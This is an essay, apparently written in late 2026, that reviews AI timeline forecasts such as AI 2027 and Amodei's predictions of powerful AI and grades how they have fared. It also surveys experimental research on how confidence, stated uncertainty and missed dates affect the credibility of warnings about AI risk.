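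By August 2026 the team had a new forecasting method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a simple version. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the *extra* speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation of coding in the spring of 2028.

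The forecast date depends heavily on the speed-up assumed at the start. Anthropic's staff, asked in April, estimated their own speed-up at about four times, which would mean coding is fully automated by about September 2027. A trial by METR found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because AI enthusiasts were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives the spring of 2029. Kokotajlo was encouraged that this method, the task-length method and one based on revenue all gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and concede that they may have leaned towards confirming what they already believed.

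The group's large jump in November brought it close to the original *AI 2027* scenario again. It would have been too early to call the scenario discredited in January, and it is still too early to call it vindicated.

### Grading the scenario so far

Nobody can grade the scenario's main prediction yet because 2027 hasn't begun, but its predictions for 2025 and much of 2026 can be checked. The results below come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and the August update.

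| *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| That company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that by October |
| Rivals are 3–9 months behind the leader | Probably no more than two months |
| Coding automation takes off in early 2026 | Broadly right |
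| China combines its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months |

In February the authors calculated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a development predicted for 21 months after publication would take 32 months, and the rapid climb to superintelligence that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

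That 65% depends on how one counts. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories because seven of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. Progress on the length of coding tasks was 66% of the scenario's pace when they used the faulty graph and 104% when they used a typical run of the underlying model. In August they raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%, but they had also dropped some old questions, including those with disappointing benchmark results from 2025, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration.

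The written predictions are even easier to grade generously. One reader noted that the authors had graded themselves on the size of the leading company's lead without saying which company was leading. Another prediction was that companies would update their models "frequently", which could mean daily or every few months. The authors admit that some passages they marked correct described things that were already true in April 2025.

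Even careful measurement doesn't always show whether a prediction was right. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate for Anthropic (a doubled pace, with 80% of the gain due to AI) works out to about 1.8 times. The figures are close, but METR's range was wide, and the two don't measure quite the same thing.

On this record, *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress on most numerical measures and was wrong about Chinese politics, but it predicted 2025 and 2026 much better than a forecast of slow, ordinary progress would have.

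### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei's prediction is the most prominent one due soon. In March 2025 his company, Anthropic, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work for days or weeks on its own. Millions of copies could run at once, forming what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic cited his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he had written more cautiously that such AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

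*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an autumn 2025 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tries to make Anthropic's prediction testable. Under its criteria, powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all AI research, most remote white-collar work, and the remote part of most scientific research. If AI clearly can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The essay gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

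Some of Amodei's description already fits. AI has proved famous open theorems in 2026, and Amodei wrote in November that it was surpassing humans "in domain after domain". But it hasn't automated AI research. People still do much of that work at Anthropic, and AI agents' first papers on open-ended questions failed expert review. In September, Amodei hoped a slowdown could add a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, which implies they hadn't reached them yet.

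The Redwood Research essay also set out what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to arrive the following March. AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June and about five times as fast by September, then replace them entirely by December. The Anthropic staff survey would put the company ahead of the June milestone, but Kokotajlo's estimate in August was only a twofold speedup. There is no public evidence that anyone has reached the December milestone. AI is therefore behind the schedule the prediction required, but the deadline is still several months away and progress has sped up since the summer.

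Amodei made a nearer-term prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code between June and September 2025 and might be writing essentially all of it by about March 2026. The Redwood Research essay concluded that the 90% prediction hadn't come true, although the answer depends somewhat on whose code one counts. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that models were writing "most of the code" at major AI companies. That is a big change in four years but still less than essentially all, so he was right about the direction but too early.

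Amodei's dates for powerful AI have also slipped. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. In June he thought it likely if AI's scaling trends lasted "only a year or two longer", which puts the far end of his range at mid-2028, about two years away. Fifteen months earlier, in March 2025, the far end was also about two years away. He told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, which is a large margin for a forecast only two years ahead.

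Some of the apparent certainty comes from how predictions were reported. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to Amodei a "strong belief" that the "country of geniuses" would exist within a year or two, although the essay it was describing said it could take much longer. Anthropic's letter to the government, however, included neither that qualification nor a probability.

That omission will make a miss hard to interpret. If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, the result will favour the 6% forecast by a little under 2 to 1 if Anthropic meant 50%, and by more than 9 to 1 if it meant 90%. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the result will favour Anthropic's forecast by at least 8 to 1 in either case.

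## What confidence, doubt and missed dates do to credibility

Under a scoring rule, a missed date lowers only the score of the person who named it. The public may also hold the miss against other people who warn about AI, and against the idea that AI is dangerous at all.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, raised this worry in 2023, when many leading scientists and company heads had just begun to warn about extinction. He thought that AI capable of causing it was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. In that case, he imagined, AI would by 2028 have brought benefits and some of the everyday harm that AI ethics researchers had predicted, but nothing close to a catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Yet the most dangerous period would only just be starting, and political leaders would be harder to persuade because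 they would remember how foolish people looked the first time.

He advised saying plainly that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and that it may well take more than a decade. Campaigners could still argue for starting the work now, because nobody can rule out an earlier date, some of today's choices will have lasting effects, and the problems need far more time than people have given them. He also advised against antagonising researchers who focus on AI's present harms, since they were quite likely to look right in five years.

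One reader replied that even if transformative AI is 20 or 30 years away, AI will still be doing impressive things in 2033 and people will expect more to come, so few will feel misled. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. But another reader thought that people who benefit from impressive AI every day and see no disaster might decide that the warnings were wrong.

So far the evidence favors the first reader. In late 2026 forecasters are arguing about whether 2027 is too early for AI that outdoes the best human researchers, so the embarrassing lull that Ó hÉigeartaigh feared hasn't happened. But we can't learn from fast progress how the public would react to slow progress, and 2028 is still more than a year away.

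### Has anyone cried wolf yet?

In early 2025 the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse examined two versions of the charge. The broader one is that people always expect new technology to end the world. A venture capitalist had recently claimed that people expected this of trains and electricity. Hastings-Woodhouse found that Victorian doctors had worried about trains driving passengers mad, and that New Yorkers had protested about overhead wires after a series of fatal accidents, but she found nobody who expected either invention to wipe out humanity. A man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider as a threat to the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly agreed that it was safe. When she first became worried about AI, she looked for a similar consensus that it was safe and didn't find one.

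A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can later look like a false alarm. Programmers warned that the millennium bug would make computers that stored years as two digits fail at the start of 2000. They spent more than a decade fixing the problem, and very little went wrong, but many people now remember the episode as a panic. If safety research prevents an AI catastrophe, some people will say that the catastrophe was never going to happen.

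The narrower charge is that AI safety advocates have predicted particular disasters that did not happen. Hastings-Woodhouse noticed that the critics she read never cited one, so she asked for examples on Twitter. No reply contained a specific prediction of catastrophe that had already proved wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a frequent target, said in 2023 that AI would be smarter than humans within five to 20 years, a range that runs until 2043. OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 because it was concerned about misinformation and other misuse.

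Hastings-Woodhouse admitted that this was a weak search. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and her followers mostly shared her side of the debate. She also found some real mistakes. For example, The Future Society, a non-profit, had proposed strict rules for models it thought could pose an existential risk, but set the threshold so low that companies had already released models above it. Many listeners won't notice the difference between asking for a precaution and predicting a disaster. She accepted that if ten years passed without AI capable of disempowering humanity, it would be fair to say that her side had cried wolf.

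Her search came before *AI 2027* and Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. By the end of 2025, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* had compared the movement's shifting dates with Elon Musk's, who predicted for about seven years that Teslas would drive themselves within roughly a year. The essay said that moving a date once was fine, but that it was hard to tell when a reasonable adjustment became the same mistake repeated. Around the same time, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduced interviews with Hinton, Kokotajlo and others who were still worried. Staying worried is reasonable for someone with a broad forecast, though a critic could easily take it for a refusal to learn.

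AI is now more capable than the essay judged it to be, and forecasts have moved earlier again, which doesn't fit the Musk pattern. Still, a newspaper reader who read 2027, then the early 2030s, then 2027 again might sensibly give less weight to the next date.

### A year in the title

Ord warns in his Forethought essay that a forecaster who names a year may mean the median, but most listeners take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If the year passes without the predicted event, they may write off everyone associated with the forecast. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many people heard about *AI 2027*. He advises people to be less willing to say things now that would discredit them if AI takes a long time.

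Yudkowsky was harsher in an online discussion of past forecasts, where he said that calling the scenario *AI 2027* had sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, to the detriment of more cooperative people. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team would probably have changed the title if he had objected before publication. Kokotajlo had preferred *What 2027 Looks Like*, then *Crunchtime 2027*. He now thinks that only his third choice, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, would have been better.

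Someone else in the discussion doubted that the title mattered much. They argued that nobody will mind if AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that if it isn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped. This may be true of the choice of year, but a title without a year would have given critics less to mock. It might also have attracted fewer readers, as one of the title's defenders argued.

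Declining to name a year doesn't fully protect an advocate from being held to one. Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky says he doesn't know the date, yet had made a public bet about 2030 and tweeted about children not living to see kindergarten. He had also repeatedly argued against forecasts of 2050. A listener could reasonably conclude that he expected AI to be able to destroy humanity by about 2030.

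A separate discussion in 2025 considered what worried people should do if 2028 arrives and life seems much the same. One participant thought anyone whose fears came from *AI 2027* and similar forecasts should then calm down and re-evaluate. Another, whose median forecast was 2030 to 2032, said it would still feel in 2028 as though only a few years were left. Both could be right, since an uneventful 2027 is stronger evidence against some forecasts than others. But an audience can't tell a broad forecast from one that is endlessly postponed unless the speaker says in advance what would count against the forecast.

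A participant also asked whether the authors had believed in the date or had picked it to frighten people. Kokotajlo answered that he had believed the timeline was that short, and that he now gave even odds by the end of 2028. A footnote on the scenario's front page had mentioned the authors' later medians. His answer addresses the charge of manipulation but not Ord's concern, because far more people see a title than a footnote.

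Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings of imminent AGI drowned out calmer predictions and made AI companies much more powerful than they deserve to be. The warnings may have helped advertise the technology, but the companies' soaring revenue would have brought them influence anyway.

### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

These are all guesses about how an audience will react, but psychologists have tested similar questions in simpler settings, such as the courtroom. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) that an error damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it. Jarrett (2007) describes their method in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*.

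In the first experiment, 48 students read a court transcript in which the main witness was either certain or unsure. In half the versions, the witness was also wrong about when a thief had left a room. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no mistake, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the confident witness at first, but switched to the other after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day.

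The earlier mistake had no bearing on who caused the accident, but it changed whom people believed about it. Similarly, a confident mistake about AI timelines could make people doubt the danger. In a slightly more encouraging follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that credibility depends on whether people were justified in their beliefs. Someone who gave good reasons for a date that turned out wrong may therefore lose less credibility.

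All of this depends on the audience finding out about the mistake. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%, and each was either right or wrong five times in a row. In the second of their two experiments, which had 377 participants, one group learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, another never learned, and a third could give up a lottery ticket to find out. The table gives the average credibility ratings from the first two groups, where higher numbers mean more credible.

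| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser was right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Confidence made advisers more persuasive when nobody could check their advice. Participants who got no feedback moved their guesses an average of 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate, compared with 60% for an unsure adviser's. Confidence also made people less likely to check. When feedback was for sale, 35% of people with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one.

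Participants rated advisers lower for misplaced confidence, but did not clearly penalise it in their behaviour. Among those who got free feedback, how far they followed an adviser depended on the adviser's accuracy, with no detectable extra effect of confidence. The first experiment, with 184 participants, had the same result.

### Admitting doubt without losing the audience

A speaker can sound confident and still give uncertain advice. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons distinguished the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability, or who called one outcome more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, people were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain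 Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, that people disliked hearing a confident-sounding adviser add "probably".

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people follow advice, rather than just like it, in 12 more studies with 17,615 participants. Most of the studies were about sport. Some participants read that a statistical model's best prediction for a football game was 45 points in total. Others also read that the total had a 75% chance of being between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

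Stating uncertainty vaguely can reduce trust in a figure much more than giving a numerical range. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, either alone, with a minimum and maximum, or with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the figure was 4.52 alone, 4.31 with the range (a difference that could be due to chance) and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Across all four experiments, ranges made almost no difference to trust in the people behind the figures. A test with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article also found no detectable harm from giving a range.

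In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries. A range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source, while the vague sentence reduced both. They then tested a forecast on 2,309 people in the UK. Some read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, with a range of 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust in the forecast or the forecasters.

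Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust, and they cite another COVID-19 study in which a range for future deaths lowered trust in scientists. Gaertig and Simmons cite more favourable results from climate research. In a study by Joslyn and LeClerc, people trusted projections of temperature and sea level more when the scientists gave a 90% interval, and Howe and colleagues reported similar effects in 2019. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that audiences were divided in early research on health risks, with between 25% and 49% of people seeing ranges as honest and competent and between 8% and 20% seeing them as dishonest and incompetent.

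These results suggest using numbers to express uncertainty about timelines. "Nobody knows when it will come" resembles the vague sentence that did worst. "There is about a one in five chance within five years, and an even chance by 2038" gives Ord's forecast in the form that did little or no harm. But Ord's range is far wider than any tested. The top of the football range was twice the bottom, while the top of Ord's 80% interval, at 100 years, is about 33 times the bottom. People might find a range that wide useless, even if it is honest.

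### What false alarms do

If missing a fire is much worse than an unnecessary evacuation, engineers have good reason to set an alarm to go off at the slightest sign of smoke, even if it is usually wrong. But *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how workers who hear many false alarms may stop trusting the system, and then respond slowly or not at all.

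Warnings about AI have the same difficulty. If a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a warning, then nine out of ten warnings given at that probability will not be followed by a catastrophe, and the people who gave them will have done nothing wrong.

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* argues that the public's response to volcano alerts weakens most when people treat each one as a yes-or-no prediction. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire services do when they announce days of high fire danger. It also points out that failing to warn of an eruption can do severe and lasting damage to trust.

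The cry-wolf effect doesn't always appear. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which people watching for road hazards ignored warning sounds that included false alarms, whether or not the warnings were generally reliable. But it also cites simulator studies in which drivers heeded warnings about equally often despite different rates of false alarms.

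### How much of this applies to AI

Nobody can now check the claim that AI could end in catastrophe by 2100, so it resembles the advice given in the experiment without feedback, where confident advisers did best. This gives some support to a reader of Hastings-Woodhouse's essay who thought that heavily hedged warnings would never produce urgent political action. The reader expected any loss of credibility to matter mainly among technical people rather than the public or politicians.

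If a warning includes a date, anyone can see when that date has passed. Until then the speaker benefits from sounding confident, but afterwards may be in the same position as an adviser who was confident and wrong. The danger itself will still be untested, so the missed date could be the only result the public can use to judge the warning.

The experiments also differ from the AI debate in ways that limit how well their results apply to it. Participants usually judged one or two people over a few minutes, while warnings about AI come from many people over many years. None of the experiments shows the effect Ord fears, in which one person's mistake discredits another person. False alarms about AI takeover are probably more damaging than false fire alarms, though this is an inference and has not been measured. People know that buildings sometimes burn, but they have never seen a true alarm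 about AI takeover.

There is also a limit to how much credibility is worth saving, because a good reputation in 2035 won't help advocates whose warning was needed in 2027. Someone replying to the essay about the AI bubble wanted advocates to return to the style common before ChatGPT, when they stressed their uncertainty but defended the expected value of the work. The same person wondered whether such modesty would lose them too much influence if AI really does come soon.

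### Stressing the early years honestly

A speaker who shares Ord's forecast has good reasons to talk almost entirely about the next five years, including that the world would be least prepared for an early arrival. A doctor who sees a 20% chance that a lump is cancerous may likewise spend most of the appointment discussing cancer, but must not let the patient leave believing that they have it.

For AI, this means stating the chance of early arrival, saying that a later date is more likely, and explaining the emphasis. A speaker might say, "There is about a one in five chance that AI transforms the world within five years. It will probably take longer, perhaps decades, but we are least ready for the early case, so I want to discuss that." If the speaker leaves out the second sentence, the rest is still true, but many listeners will come away with a false belief. A sceptic who says that AI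 will probably take more than five years has the same duty to mention the one in five chance that it won't.

A participant in the 2025 discussion thought that speakers should also allow for the fact that startling forecasts spread further than dull ones, regardless of merit, before deciding how much extra attention the early years deserve. Authors can't control what other people share, but they can choose their own titles and opening lines.

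Another participant suspected that most people turn a 10% chance of disaster into either "it won't happen" or "it's certain". If so, stressing the early years may only move them from one mistake to the other. This is a guess, but it is a reason to compare the probability with a familiar risk of about the same size.

Speakers can also mislead by sounding too uncertain. If Kokotajlo had told audiences in 2025 only that nobody knows, he would have concealed a forecast that most of them would have wanted to hear. One person in the discussion of his title argued that people who believe the date is near should say so loudly, partly so that they can admit they were wrong if it passes. Emphasizing uncertainty is honest when the speaker's forecast is broad. A speaker with a narrower forecast can still say that others disagree, but should give the forecast too.

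Doctors are also tempted to keep quiet about doubt, because patients dislike it. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* argues that people can be unsure of a number and still be sure what to do. A patient told that a drug has between a 10% and a 70% chance of relieving chronic pain might be quite certain they want it. A minister given an equally wide forecast for AI could be just as certain that the government should fund safety research.

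## Experiments on messages about AI risk

The experiments on confidence were mostly about witnesses, football scores and strangers' weights. Fewer studies have tested messages about AI, and one of them varied the timeline.

### Does a nearer date worry people more?

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told three randomly chosen groups that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group got no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as a universal basic income and limits on automation.

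A campaigner might expect the 2026 group to be the most alarmed. The abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies. The three warnings taken together raised concern but left policy views unchanged. A longer account, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because people found it more credible than imminent disruption. (The same account says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but any such difference was too small to separate from chance.)

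This doesn't show that distant dates work better. Only the 2060 group differed clearly from the control group, but the 2026 and 2060 groups could still be much the same. With about 610 people in each group, the study would miss a real difference of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out people's answers are) more often than not. It is therefore good evidence against a large effect of urgency but weak evidence against a small one.

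The explanation about credibility is plausible. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, many respondents put human-level AI and uncontrollable superintelligence more than 20 years away. Someone with that view may not believe a claim that AI will take over most professions within two years. If disbelief explains the result, the result could be different now, because AI has improved so much since March 2024 that a near date sounds less strange.

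Menon and Zhang were testing a more general idea, that people take a risk more seriously when it feels close. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a more forceful way to make a risk feel close. Some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives after the risk had come true. Others read an expert-written story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

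| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Policy views, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy views, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Both experiments made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount, but policy views moved much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less. They also changed the questions between experiments, which may explain part of the gap.

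None of these studies deals with catastrophe. Most people can picture losing a job and know roughly what a government might do about it, which isn't true of extinction. Menon and Zhang also varied only the predicted date. None of their participants read a hedged forecast or a statement that nobody knows when the technology will come, so the experiment doesn't show whether admitting uncertainty persuades people better than a dated prediction.

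### Can an argument change someone's P(doom)?

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll in which AI Impacts, the research group behind the large survey of AI researchers, asked about 570 Americans about arguments that AI is dangerous. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

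In the main round, with 500 people, 20% (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it, and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 15.

In the first round, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, often while calling the argument fairly compelling, and only seven raised it. The pollsters think this happened because they had listed counterarguments under each argument. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. They compared different rounds instead of assigning counterarguments at random, so something else could have caused the change, but the reversal is large enough to be worrying. Campaigners who test a message without counterarguments may see an effect that disappears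 once an opponent replies.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It claimed to explain how AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third-worst argument at raising people's risk estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their P(doom) from 26% to 0%. These results make it hard to trust people's own ratings of how persuasive a message is.

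The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates, which surprised the pollsters because advocates use it constantly. A reader pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction. Before reading anything, participants had a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%, so the 5% figure may have reassured them.

If that reader is right, the uncertainty framing has a problem, because it often relies on a modest number. "Even a 5% chance is too high" could lower the estimate of a listener who had vaguely thought 20%. But the public's percentages depend so much on the answer format that a lower one may not mean less concern. In these polls, people gave substantially lower answers when they chose from buttons that included "under 1%" than when they typed a number or moved a slider. The ranking is also uncertain because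 there were only about 45 people per argument. A better test would give several large groups the same argument, each with a figure of 5%, a figure of 20% or no figure.

Messages look much more persuasive when researchers ask people whether they have changed their minds. In a small pilot by Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures may overstate the effect, because people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

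### An hour with a confident speaker

A live event can shift people's views on AI risk more than a paragraph of text can. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered a moderator's questions and objections for 35 minutes, and took audience questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 filled in matching surveys before and after. Their median P(doom) rose from 50% to 70%.

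That jump exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. Such a move raises the midpoint by 20 points, even though it can happen when only a few people change their answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also gives the average, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer.

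Most of the movement came from people who knew less about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense because newcomers have more to learn from a first hearing. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger effects in people who knew little about the topics studied. The decline among the experts amounts to two people.

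The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many people would have changed their views after an hour with an equally good sceptic. The audience was self-selected, and 93% already agreed before the talk that the risk should be a global priority. Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, wrote the study. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

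Soares is nearly certain of the danger but declines to guess when it will come. The result suggests that a speaker can change an audience's views without naming a year. It doesn't show that his certainty helped, because no one gave a less certain version of the same talk.

### Extinction against jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence against talking about extinction. Two of its authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

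They used *best-worst scaling*, also called MaxDiff. A participant sees four of the messages, chosen at random, and picks the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw each message three or four times on average. A simple way of scoring a message is

(times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

Best-worst scaling asks people to pick the best and worst messages. A message that everyone always picks as best scores 1, and one that everyone always picks as worst scores −1. If people instead rate messages from 1 to 5, many will give everything a 4, and some will be more generous than others. Making them choose avoids both problems.

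Among the themes tested, jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The three messages about children did about equally well, while a single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. But the method can't show that, because every time one message wins, another has to lose. Suppose that four messages have these effects on two audiences (the numbers are invented):

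| Message | Extra signatures on a petition per 100 people, audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 12 | 3 |
| Children | 11 | 2 |
| Weapons | 10 | 0 |
| Extinction | 9 | −2 |

The message about extinction ranks last in both audience A and audience B. It works very well in audience A, though the other messages work even better, but it drives people away in audience B. Best-worst scaling would give much the same ranking for both audiences. To tell the two audiences apart, researchers need a control group that sees no message, and preferably a real petition for people to sign.

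The ranking is still useful to someone who has 30 seconds of airtime and has to choose one subject. It is less useful to someone who wants support for a policy that deals only with catastrophe, because a listener who is worried about jobs may want retraining instead. Even when the subject was jobs, people in the study's focus groups rarely connected the threat to political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

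Arguments about present harms may appeal to people partly because those harms, unlike a future extinction, have identifiable victims. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read a story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than those with statistics, apparently because they were more vivid.

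In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. 31% disagreed. When explaining why, 36% of them mentioned other priorities, often climate change, 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not a threat *yet*.

Many in the last group seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it today. One answer is a dated prediction that AI could cause extinction soon. Rethink Priorities suggested answering instead that preparations have to start well in advance. This doesn't require short timelines, and it combines the uncertainty framing with the argument about slow research. Nobody seems to have tested which answer works better on this group, although they are the obvious people to test.

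### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Some AI ethics researchers complain instead that warnings of extinction distract people from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. They read the headlines and opening lines of five news articles about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none.

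The extinction headlines modestly increased how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When the third experiment asked about the same thing on a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically reliable.

The evidence on distraction is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many, some will look significant by chance. Once corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

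In every group, people remained more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so, though they rated both kinds of harm about equally serious if they happened. This fits Seismic's ranking but doesn't support its stronger conclusion, because here the extinction message did raise concern about extinction. A few headlines in a survey can't show whether years of coverage could draw money or officials' time away from present harms, which is the critics' main worry.

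### Lawmakers and AI researchers

Most of these studies used members of the public, but advocates often want to persuade a few people with power or expertise. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send each legislator one of six emails inviting them to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of faulty facial recognition. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version just introduced the think tank.

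Legislators who were emailed a story were 30% more likely to click or sign up than those who got the control email, and emails with expert information did about as well. Whether the email stressed economic competition or ethics made little difference for either party. Legislators in states that hadn't yet passed any AI laws were more likely to engage.

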